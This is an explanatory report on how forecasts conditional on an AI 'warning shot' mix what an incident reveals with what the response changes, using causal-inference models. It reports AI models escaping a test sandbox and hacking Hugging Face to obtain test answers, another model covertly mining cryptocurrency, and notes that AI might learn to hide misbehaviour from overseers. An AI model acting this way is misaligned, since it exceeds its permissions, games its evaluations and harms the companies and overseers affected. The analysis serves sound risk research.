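# Separating what an AI warning shot reveals from what it changes in estimates of catastrophe

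## Warning shots and conditional estimates of catastrophe

An AI warning shot is an incident involving an AI system, or a discovery about how such a system behaves, that stops short of catastrophe but that many people take as a sign of greater danger to come. Catastrophe here usually means human extinction or the collapse of civilisation through AI, though each forecasting study sets its own threshold. Forecasters who estimate the chance of catastrophe often also give a conditional estimate, which is what the chance would be if a particular warning shot occurred. Conditional estimates are hard to interpret because a warning shot shows people how dangerous AI already was and also prompts them to do something about it.

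### Three recent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do.

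The term "warning shot" appeared in the press within days, as in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) collected reactions. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long called for a halt to this kind of development, said people should take the hack as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was more skeptical. He said that the abilities that let a model attack also let it help defenders, and that a story about dangerous models suits a company that needs to raise money. His doubts may well be right, but the incident would still be a warning shot as this report uses the term, because the definition requires only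 that many people read it as a sign of worse to come.

An earlier case involved deliberate misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, tricked the company's Claude Code tool into attacking roughly thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. This is stronger evidence about what attackers can do with AI than about whether AI systems will escape their developers' control.

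In a third, less well-documented case, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from one source who spoke to CNN. A close call like this becomes a warning shot only once people hear of it and draw the wider lesson.

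Almost immediately after the incident, OpenAI tightened controls on its own infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research. Two days after the disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. By the end of September, there had also been a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Forecasters have to consider these responses because some of them might change what happens next, even though a bill and a hearing are far from making the world safer.

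### Why forecasters ask for conditional estimates

Most publicly stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are unconditional. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Such an estimate is hard to learn from because nobody can score it for years, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred. Two people who give very different estimates also have no obvious way to find out what they disagree about.

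Forecasters therefore look for nearer events that would change the estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compare this with climate forecasting, where knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help a forecaster estimate how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100, though it would not settle the number. For AI, they interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. They asked each for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then asked which plausible events would change that probability substantially, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

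Two of these have "warning shot" in their names. One covers AI systems taking over administrative power, and resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several listed things in some country, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other covers power-seeking, and resolves positively if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost above $5 million, after it has done something like amassing resources, manipulating people or hacking. The power-seeking question therefore depends on the developers' reaction as well as the AI's behaviour. The public can make similar forecasts in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on the forecasting platform Metaculus that pairs four of the study's indicators with the extinction question.

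### Conditional probability, updating and relative risk

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. If U stands for catastrophe and W for a warning shot, P(U) is the overall probability of catastrophe, and P(U given W) is its probability assuming a warning shot occurs.

A fire alarm makes a good small example. Take 100,000 nights, spread over many similar buildings, with these invented figures:

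| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fire | 900 | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| All nights | 990 | 99,010 | 100,000 |

The probability of fire on any given night is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The probability of fire given that the alarm sounds depends only on the 990 nights when it sounds. There is a fire on 90 of those nights, and burnt toast sets off the alarm on most of the others, so the probability is one in eleven, or about 9%.

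Raising the probability of a fire from 0.1% to 9% after hearing the alarm is an example of Bayesian updating. The calculation is easiest in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of fire are 1 to 999. The alarm sounds on 90% of nights with a fire and on about 0.9% of nights without one, so it is about 100 times as likely to sound if there is a fire. Multiplying the old odds by 100 gives new odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of about one in eleven. How far evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An alarm that sounded just as often without a fire as with one would not change the odds.

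On a night when the alarm stays silent, the chance of fire drops to about 0.01%, a tenth of what it was. It must drop if an alarm would raise it, because the overall probability is an average of the probabilities with and without an alarm, weighted by how often each case occurs. A forecaster who would raise her estimate of catastrophe after a warning shot must therefore be willing to lower it, at least slightly, if the period passes without one.

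Relative risk here means the conditional estimate divided by the unconditional one, P(U given W) / P(U), so it is above 1 when the supposition raises the estimate and below 1 when it lowers it. (Epidemiologists usually divide by the risk among people without the exposure instead, which gives a somewhat different number.) McCaslin and colleagues give an example with made-up figures for a vaccine. A person known to have had the vaccine is half as likely to catch the infection as someone whose status is unknown, a relative risk of 0.5. Learning that the same person has come into contact with the virus multiplies the estimate by 3.5.

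### What an arrow adds

None of these quantities reveals why two things go together. For that, researchers draw causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means "influences". The arrow is silent on whether the influence is upward or downward, so a diagram needs numbers or words beside it. For the fire alarm, with injuries as the outcome of interest, the diagram has two routes:

- fire → injuries
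- fire → alarm → people leave → injuries

Fire causes both the alarm and the injuries, so the two would be correlated even if everybody slept through the noise. The alarm also changes how people behave, which makes injuries less likely.

The two routes can work in opposite directions, as when a fire alarm indicates a higher chance of injury but also reduces it. Suppose half of all fires injure someone when no alarm sounds, but only one in ten do when it sounds, because people get out. Suppose also that nobody gets hurt on nights without a fire. In the table's 100,000 nights, the 90 fires with an alarm lead to injuries on 9 nights and the 10 silent fires on 5, for a total of 14. The chance of injury on a night when the alarm sounds is then 9 in 990, about 65 times the chance on an average night. Yet if the landlord removed every alarm, injuries would occur on 50 nights instead of 14. The relative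 risk of 65 correctly describes those nights, but anyone who took it for the effect of the alarm would wrongly conclude that removing alarms prevents injuries.

A warning can prompt action without being evidence of danger, and vice versa. Pressing a fire alarm's test button empties the building but is no evidence of fire. If the alarm rings where nobody inside can hear it, its flashing light is still good evidence of fire to a passer-by, but the alarm gets nobody out of the building.

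McCaslin and colleagues state in a footnote that the links in their forecasters' conditional trees may be causal but need not be, and that their interviews did not probe which were. This was a reasonable choice for finding informative questions, but it means that a factor on one of those links could reflect what the event reveals, what it changes, or both.

### One number, two readings

In the AI case, alignment difficulty corresponds to the fire. It means how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. If alignment is hard, both alarming incidents and catastrophe are more likely. The response to the warning shot corresponds to people leaving the building, and it includes whatever developers, governments and the public do because the warning shot occurred. A vigorous response might make catastrophe less likely, but a botched one could make it more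 likely, for example by speeding up a race between countries.

Supposing that a warning shot has occurred can change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe in two ways. The incident shows that AI is more dangerous than expected, which raises the estimate, and it alerts people to the danger, which may lower it. A single number doesn't separate these effects. A forecaster whose estimate falls might think the incident revealed little, or that it revealed a great deal and governments would act decisively. One whose estimate doesn't change might think warning shots are irrelevant, or that they have two large effects that cancel out.

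Forecasters consider both evidence of danger and how society reacts to it. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Three of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, one of them from 60% to 30%, because the public and policymakers had begun to take the risk seriously. The study's conditional questions asked for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 "conditional on this question resolving positively". This standard wording leaves each participant to decide how much of the world's reaction to imagine.

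For someone who only wants a prediction, an estimate that combines what a warning shot reveals with what it changes is mostly harmless. An insurer, or a person deciding how much to save for old age, wants to know how likely catastrophe is now that the incident has happened, including the effect of people's reactions, and doesn't need to know how much each part contributed. The forecaster still needs to have considered both parts, because an estimate that leaves out the reactions will mislead a buyer who assumes they are included.

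Someone choosing a policy also needs to know what a warning shot changes. Ortutay and colleagues reported that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Whether that is a good idea depends on what happens when an incident that would have stayed secret becomes public. The models are equally dangerous whether or not the incident is disclosed, so a high probability of catastrophe given a warning shot is no argument for keeping incidents quiet, just as the 65 was no argument against alarms.

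A low conditional estimate can mislead a legislator in a different way. Suppose it is low because forecasters expect Congress to pass strong rules after a serious incident. A senator who is reassured by the estimate and votes against those rules makes them less likely to pass, which undermines the basis for the low estimate.

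## How one conditional probability mixes two effects

The fire alarm's diagram carries over to AI with few changes. Let D stand for alignment difficulty and R for the response, with W for the warning shot and U for catastrophe as before. Four arrows connect them:

- D → W: the harder alignment is, the more often AI systems misbehave in ways that alarm people.
- D → U: the harder alignment is, the more likely catastrophe becomes.
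- W → R: a warning shot makes developers, governments and the public more likely to act.
- R → U: their actions change the chance of catastrophe.

As with the alarm, two routes connect the warning shot to catastrophe. One follows the arrows forward from W through R to U. The other goes backward from W to D, then forward to U. A warning shot doesn't make alignment harder, so this second route carries information but no causal effect.

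The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes both effects in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that if early AI agents lie to people, break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources, that is important evidence about how well their developers' alignment techniques work. He also expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which could help prevent something worse.

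### Seeing a warning shot and causing one

Much of the mathematics for telling such routes apart comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) describes one of his examples, in which the season influences both whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on themselves can't infer either from its being on, even though the pavement gets just as wet.

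Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. In his models, each variable has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and some background chance. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the do-operator as replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On the diagram, this erases every arrow that points into X and keeps every arrow that leaves it. If someone turns the sprinkler on by hand, for example, the season no longer influences whether it runs.

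For warning shots, do(W) means that something outside the model makes a shot happen, regardless of how hard alignment is. This removes the arrow from D to W, so the shot gives no reason to revise one's opinion of D. The arrows from W to R and from R to U stay, so people react as they would to any other shot. The forecaster removes the arrow only for this hypothetical and can still hold that difficulty influences real warning shots.

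Observational conditioning means supposing that a warning shot has happened and updating on everything this implies. Interventional conditioning, written do(W), means supposing that someone or something makes the shot happen. No real event fits do(W) perfectly. The closest might be a case where an operator's typing error made a harmless system take a series of alarming actions, and the public still saw them as a sign of worse to come.

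The two kinds of conditioning can give very different answers. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that they differ in an extreme case, where a common cause fully determines two variables that have no influence on each other. In the AI version of this case, a warning shot and a catastrophe would each occur if and only if alignment is hard, and no response to the shot would make any difference. Seeing a shot would then raise the probability of catastrophe to 1, while causing one would leave it unchanged, equal to the probability that alignment is hard.

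### The adjustment formula

In less extreme cases, a forecaster can calculate the interventional probability from ordinary conditional ones. For the four-arrow diagram the formula is:

P(U given do(W)) = sum over d of P(d) × P(U given W, d)

Here d runs over the possible levels of difficulty, which in the model below are just "hard" and "easy". The forecaster works out how likely catastrophe is after a shot if alignment is hard, and how likely it is after a shot if alignment is easy. She then averages the two, using the probabilities of hard and easy that she held before hearing of any shot. The observational version averages the same two numbers with different weights:

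P(U given W) = sum over d of P(d given W) × P(U given W, d)

The whole difference between seeing and causing lies in whether the shot has changed her mind about D.

The formula is valid only if the variables one averages over meet two conditions. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, they must together block every back-door path, which is Pearl's term for a path from W to U that starts with an arrow pointing into W. Also, none of them may be a descendant of W, meaning something that W influences directly or indirectly. The four-arrow diagram has a single back-door path, W ← D → U, and averaging over D blocks it. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives a special case in which one averages over all the direct causes of the variable one intervenes on, and this is enough. Here that variable is W, and D is its only direct cause.

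The formula also requires that shots be possible at every level of difficulty, since P(U given W, easy) is undefined if shots never occur when alignment is easy. The imagined shot must also get the same reaction as a natural one. If everyone knew that an activist had staged it, they might dismiss it, and the formula would overstate its effect.

Galles and Pearl had in mind someone with data, such as a newcomer who has watched an expert run a production plant and wants to predict what will happen when he works the controls himself. Nobody has a record of many worlds with and without AI warning shots, so a forecaster can instead use the formula to check whether her opinions about difficulty, responses and catastrophe are consistent, and to calculate what they imply.

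### A worked model

The inputs to the following model are invented, purely for illustration:

- Alignment is hard with probability 0.4, and otherwise easy.
- A warning shot occurs with probability 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy.
- The response is strong with probability 0.5 after a shot and 0.1 without one. Otherwise it is weak.
- With a weak response, catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. A strong response halves either figure.

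A strong response can occur without a shot because governments sometimes act on other grounds. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in 10,000 imaginary worlds that match these probabilities exactly:

| | Worlds | With a strong response | Ending in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, shot | 2,400 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Hard, no shot | 1,600 | 160 | 760 |
| Easy, shot | 1,200 | 600 | 45 |
| Easy, no shot | 4,800 | 480 | 228 |
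| All | 10,000 | 2,440 | 1,933 |

The 900 catastrophes occur among the 2,400 worlds where alignment is hard and a warning shot occurs. Half of these worlds have a strong response, and a quarter of those 1,200 end in catastrophe, which makes 300. The other 1,200 have a weak response, and half of them end in catastrophe, which makes 600.

A shot occurs in 3,600 of the 10,000 worlds, and alignment is hard in 2,400 of those, so P(hard given W) is 0.667, up from a P(hard) of 0.4. Catastrophe follows in 945 of the 3,600, so P(U given W) is 0.2625. Of the 6,400 worlds without a shot, a quarter are hard and 988 end in catastrophe, so P(U given no W) is 0.154. Over all 10,000 worlds, P(U) is 0.193.

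For do(W), imagine that a shot occurs in every one of the 10,000 worlds. Alignment is still hard in just 4,000 of them. After a shot, catastrophe has a probability of 0.375 if alignment is hard (900 in 2,400) and 0.0375 if it is easy (45 in 1,200). The adjustment formula gives:

P(U given do(W)) = 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.0375 = 0.1725

If something prevents the shot in every world instead, the corresponding probabilities are 0.475 and 0.0475:

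P(U given do(no W)) = 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.2185

| | Shot | No shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing it | 0.2625 | 0.154 | +0.108 |
| Causing it | 0.1725 | 0.2185 | −0.046 |

Observing a shot rather than none raises the estimated probability of catastrophe by 10.8 percentage points. Causing a shot rather than preventing one lowers it by 4.6 points. A forecaster can consistently hold both views because they follow from a single set of beliefs.

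These differences compare a shot with no shot. A forecaster who doesn't yet know whether a shot will occur puts the probability of catastrophe between the two, at 0.193. She raises her estimate by 0.069 if she learns of a shot and lowers it by 0.039 if the period ends without one. The relative risk is 0.2625 / 0.193, or about 1.36, even though warning shots make the world safer in this model, as alarms did in the earlier one.

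The model also shows why analysts should not average over the response (R) as well as difficulty (D). R is a descendant of the warning shot (W), and the back-door conditions rule out adjusting for descendants of W. In the model, a shot affects catastrophe only through the response, so when difficulty and response are both held fixed, the probability of catastrophe is the same with or without a shot. An analyst who averaged over both would get 0.193 either way and wrongly conclude that warning shots have no effect.

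### Splitting the observed gap

Dividing the 0.108 into an evidential and a causal effect requires the probability of catastrophe in the worlds where a shot occurred, if people had responded only as they would have without the shot. The table doesn't contain this probability.

Pearl has a three-step method for such questions, which Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, summarise. The steps are to update on what happened, change the model to reflect the supposition, and then predict with the changed model. For the warning shot:

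1. Learn that a shot occurred, and raise the probability that alignment is hard from 0.4 to 0.667.
2. Take the shot away, so that a strong response has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5.
3. Work out the chance of catastrophe: 0.667 × 0.475 + 0.333 × 0.0475 = 0.3325.

This is how dangerous those worlds would have been if nobody had noticed the warning. It is well above the 0.154 for worlds without a shot, though the response is the same in both cases. The difference of +0.178 is the evidential effect, and it comes entirely from the larger share of worlds where alignment is hard. The actual figure for worlds with a shot is 0.2625, which is 0.070 lower than 0.3325, because people did notice. That −0.070 is the causal effect in those worlds:

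+0.178 − 0.070 = +0.108

A forecaster who reports 0.2625 has already included the effect of the response. Anyone who puts her number into a risk model and then lowers it to account for regulation counts that effect twice.

### Two causal effects, and the question each answers

The model has now produced two causal effects, both comparing a shot with no shot while each world's difficulty stays the same. The effect is −0.070 for the 3,600 worlds where a shot occurs and −0.046 for all 10,000.

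A shot reduces risk more in the worlds that have one because those worlds are more dangerous to begin with. The stronger response cuts risk by about 21% in both groups of worlds, so the absolute reduction is larger where the risk is higher. Risk falls from 0.3325 to 0.2625 in worlds with a shot, and from 0.2185 to 0.1725 across all worlds. In the 3,600 worlds with a shot, the response prevents 252 catastrophes. In the other 6,400, where alignment is usually easy, a shot would have prevented 208, an effect of −0.0325. The total is 460 catastrophes in 10,000 worlds, an average reduction of 0.046.

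The effect of treatment on the treated is statisticians' term for the effect among cases where the event happened. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, introduce it with a patient who has accepted a painful dose of serum and wonders whether it was worth it. The serum's effect on an average person is the wrong comparison for him, since doctors gave it to people they thought needed it. Their formula for this case weights the probabilities of the outcome without the treatment by the characteristics of the treated, which is why the third step above uses weights of 0.667 and 0.333.

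"Potential Outcomes Causal Model", a chapter in the economics textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, gives a more dramatic example. A perfect doctor knows whether surgery or chemotherapy would give each of ten cancer patients a longer life, and chooses accordingly. Compared with chemotherapy, surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the five patients who get it and would have shortened the other five's lives by an average of 3.2 years, so its average effect across all ten is a gain of 0.6 years. Yet the surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4. Comparing the two averages makes surgery look slightly harmful, because the doctor's choices made the groups different.

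For warning shots, −0.070 is the change in risk from people taking an incident as a warning, given that the incident happened. A historian assessing the Hugging Face break-in would want that number. The −0.046 is the difference in risk, estimated before the outcome is known, between a world certain to get a warning shot and one certain not to. It suits a choice that applies whether or not a shot would have happened anyway. Someone thinking of staging a demonstration because no shot has occurred would want the −0.0325. The wording of the question determines which of these a forecaster supplies.

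The choice of causal effect also changes how much of the gap remains to count as evidential:

| Causal effect measured in | Causal part | Remainder | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a shot | −0.070 | +0.178 | +0.108 |
| All worlds | −0.046 | +0.154 | +0.108 |
| Worlds without a shot | −0.0325 | +0.141 | +0.108 |

Plecko and Bareinboim use the all-worlds version. They define the experimental spurious effect of an event as the probability of catastrophe when the event is observed minus the probability when it is caused. This effect is +0.090 for a shot (0.2625 − 0.1725) and −0.064 for no shot (0.154 − 0.2185). They prove that the observed gap always equals the overall causal effect plus the spurious effect for a shot minus the spurious effect for no shot, which here is −0.046 + 0.090 − (−0.064).

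All three splits are arithmetically correct. The one with +0.178 best fits how people usually talk about a warning shot, because it starts from an incident that has happened and separates what the incident revealed from what it changed. But two forecasters with identical beliefs could report evidential effects of 0.178 and 0.154 if they hadn't agreed on a definition.

### When the effects cancel

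In this model, what the shot reveals raises the probability of catastrophe more than the response to it lowers that probability. This isn't inevitable, but a response that only halves the risk could not reverse it here. Even if every shot led to a strong response, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.175 after a shot, still above the 0.154 without one.

Suppose instead that a strong response removes 80% of the risk, with the probabilities of hard alignment and of a shot unchanged. If every response were weak, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.35 with a shot and 0.1625 without one. Without a shot, a strong response still has a probability of 0.1, which lowers 0.1625 to 0.1495. For the probability of catastrophe to be the same with a shot, responses to shots must remove about 57% of the risk on average. Since a strong response removes 80%, the probability of a strong response after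 a shot must be 0.716.

The conditional estimate is then 0.1495 with or without a shot, so the observed gap is zero and the relative risk is 1. Yet the evidential effect is +0.17 and the causal effect in worlds with a shot is −0.17. Causing a shot would lower the probability of catastrophe from 0.21 to 0.10. This benefit is much larger than in the original model, which showed a clear gap.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) recounts an example of this kind of cancellation that Hesslow gave in 1976. Birth control pills can affect the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women. Both effects in Hesslow's example are causal, whereas one of a warning shot's two effects only provides information, but they can also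 cancel and leave the estimated probability of catastrophe unchanged.

Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that effects on different routes don't cancel exactly. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, explains the reasoning behind this assumption, called Faithfulness. Exact cancellation is possible, but almost any small change in the sizes of the effects would end it. The cancellation at 0.716 is just as fragile. At 0.7 the gap would be slightly positive, and at 0.75 slightly negative.

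Kennaway points out that control systems, which are very common, cancel effects by design. A thermostat turns up the heating when the weather gets colder, so the indoor temperature barely follows the weather even though the weather affects it. In his simulation of a simple controller, the correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, although the output directly influenced that quantity. The correlation between the output and the outside disturbance was −0.999, although the two had no direct link. If governments responded to AI danger as reliably as a thermostat does to cold, the worst warning signs might come with no increase in the risk of catastrophe. A legislator who concluded that the warnings didn't matter would be mistaken, because the governments' response to them would be what kept the risk from rising.

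The two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, because governments don't respond to warnings that reliably. Partial cancellation is a more serious problem in practice, since it doesn't require the effects to match. A relative risk of 1.1 could come from two small effects or from two very large ones that mostly cancel, and no forecaster's estimates are precise enough for the difference between 1.1 and 1 to mean much.

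Estimating the risk of catastrophe separately for each level of difficulty shows the hidden effect. In the cancelled model, if alignment is hard, the probability of catastrophe is 0.21 after a shot and 0.46 without one. If alignment is easy, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05. A shot more than halves the risk in both cases. The overall figures hide this because alignment is hard in a much larger share of worlds with a shot than of worlds without one.

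### What the four arrows leave out

The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if difficulty is the sole common cause of warning shots and catastrophe, and it probably isn't. AI capability is an obvious second one. Carlsmith argues that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop, so warning shots may become rarer as systems improve, even if alignment does not. Such systems would also be more dangerous if misaligned. Capability could therefore raise the chance of catastrophe while lowering the chance of a warning shot, whereas difficulty raises the chance of a shot. At first, though, greater capability could make warning shots more likely, since a system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can misbehave in the most worrying ways, such as acting well in testing while planning to seek power later.

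A forecaster can account for capability by averaging over every combination of difficulty and capability instead of difficulty alone. With two levels of each, she needs four probabilities of catastrophe after a shot instead of two, and each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number. She also has to identify each factor before she can include it.

The effect of institutional quality is harder to predict. A competent regulator might prevent many incidents, or might uncover ones that a weaker regulator would have missed. It would probably also make a strong response more likely and catastrophe less likely. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, gives a similar example. Forecasts on a play-money market implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Perhaps the zone itself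 would lead to clashes between aircraft. Or perhaps declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive people who would also send in tanks. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, so they can't show which is right.

The model's numbers may be wrong even if its causal arrows are right. It assumes that a strong response halves the risk whether alignment is hard or easy, but Carlsmith points out that recognising a problem is a long way from solving it. For example, punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people catch. If responses work worst when alignment is hard, the causal effect in worlds with a warning shot could be much closer to zero than −0.070, because alignment is hard in two thirds of those worlds.

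The response might even make things worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to build artificial general intelligence, in which a disaster would hurt both the leader and the follower. In this model, a warning shot that makes everyone expect a worse disaster does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first, and it speeds up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival to avoid the disaster. The exception is a shot bad enough to bring about new liability rules or an agreement to share the winnings. Without those, the causal effect could be zero or positive, so a rise in the conditional estimate might not be due to evidence alone.

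A warning shot may also cause damage that makes catastrophe more likely however people respond. For example, an incident could cripple power grids or leave an AI in control of thousands of stolen computers. The diagram would then need a fifth arrow, directly from W to U. The adjustment formula would still work, because P(U given W, d) includes all of the shot's effects. But the causal effect would combine the benefit of the response with the harm from the incident. To isolate the evidential effect, a forecaster would have to imagine that neither the response nor the damage had happened. If she removed only the response, she would mistake the effect of the damage for evidence that alignment is hard.

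## What a warning shot reveals about the danger

In the worked model, the whole evidential effect comes from the forecaster raising her probability that alignment is hard from 0.4 to 0.667. How far she should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the shot if alignment is hard divided by its probability if alignment is easy. With the model's invented figures, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. Her odds that alignment is hard start at 2 to 3, and multiplying them by 3 gives 2 to 1.

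The evidential effect of +0.178 compares worlds with a shot to worlds without one, so it includes the amount by which a quiet period would have lowered a forecaster's estimate. The effect of the shot alone is measured from the estimate she would make without knowing whether one had occurred. Both estimates here assume that people respond only as they would without a shot. Before she knows, she puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.2185. Learning of a shot raises it by 0.114, to 0.3325.

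### When a shot is weak evidence

The table below varies how likely shots are and leaves the rest of the model alone. The new figures are also invented.

| | Shot if hard | Shot if easy | Likelihood ratio | P(hard) after a shot | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.667 | +0.114 |
| Shots nearly certain either way | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.413 | +0.006 |
| Shot 80% likely overall | 1 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.043 |

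A forecaster might think that any company testing powerful models will have an alarming incident sooner or later. If she thinks a warning shot has a 95% chance of happening when alignment is hard and a 90% chance when it is easy, seeing one raises her estimate by about half a percentage point. She may already be very worried about AI, but the shot gives her almost no new reason to worry.

Expecting a shot also limits how far someone can update on seeing one, even if they think shots and hard alignment are closely linked. In the worked model, alignment is hard in 40% of worlds. If 80% of worlds have a shot, alignment is hard in at most half of those, even if every hard world has one. Within that limit, expecting a shot does not by itself weaken the evidence. If the chance of a shot is 0.9 when alignment is hard and 0.3 when it isn't, a shot is more likely overall than in that model, but the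 ratio is still 3 and the forecaster still ends with a 0.667 probability that alignment is hard.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further cases of worrying model behaviour, which CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. These incidents aren't independent, since they all come from one company's models, and a company that looks harder for problems after a scandal will probably find some whether alignment is hard or easy. Together they therefore raise the odds of hard alignment by less than the factor of 729 that would follow from six independent warning shots, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. An incident at another developer adds more evidence than another at OpenAI would. According to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that one of their models had connected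 to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency.

### Updates a forecaster can see coming

Joe Carlsmith thinks warning shots should make people very worried, but that people should do much of this worrying beforehand. In a 2023 essay, he argues that nobody should see more than a 1/x chance that their estimate will later rise x-fold. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% should give herself at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. This follows from the averaging rule used for the fire alarm, since a 50% chance of tripling would bring the average of her later estimates to at least 1.5 times her present one.

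The direction of an update can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, about a traveller in a boat who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so at the one-mile mark. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so he puts his chance of dying at 8%. He is also 80% sure that he will see no sign and raise that estimate to 10%. His estimates are consistent because there is a 20% chance that he will see the sign and lower his estimate to zero. In the same way, a forecaster who gives a warning shot an 80% chance can expect to become more worried, but seeing one shouldn't raise her estimate of catastrophe by more than a quarter of its current value.

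Carlsmith criticises people for sharply raising their estimates of catastrophe when they see things they had already predicted. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of doom at 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. But if asked in advance, the same person might say 10%, because the danger still feels remote. Carlsmith made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of AI arriving by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such AI existed. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

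After a warning shot, a forecaster can raise her estimated probability of catastrophe by more than the new evidence justifies, because part of the increase may correct an estimate that was too low all along. Carlsmith thinks she should make the correction anyway and just say "oops". But an analyst who attributes the whole increase to the incident will overestimate how much it revealed.

### Evidence about more than alignment

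The worked model has only one hidden condition, but real incidents reveal several. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models for cybersecurity risks, read the Hugging Face break-in as evidence about alignment. He told ChinaTechNews the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to escape and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) put more stress on capability and on how much harder AI is becoming to contain.

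Evidence about capability can change a forecaster's estimate even if her view of alignment stays the same. If models are better at hacking than she thought, dangerous systems may arrive sooner. That makes catastrophe by any given date more likely and leaves less time for safety research.

The break-in was also evidence about how careful the developer was. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses reward hacking, which means scoring well by methods the designers never intended, but it also covers gaps in safeguards and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to give up. OpenAI's technical report adds that the guardrails on its public products, which the company wasn't using in this test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The break-in also gave evidence about how well institutions cope. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports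 that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

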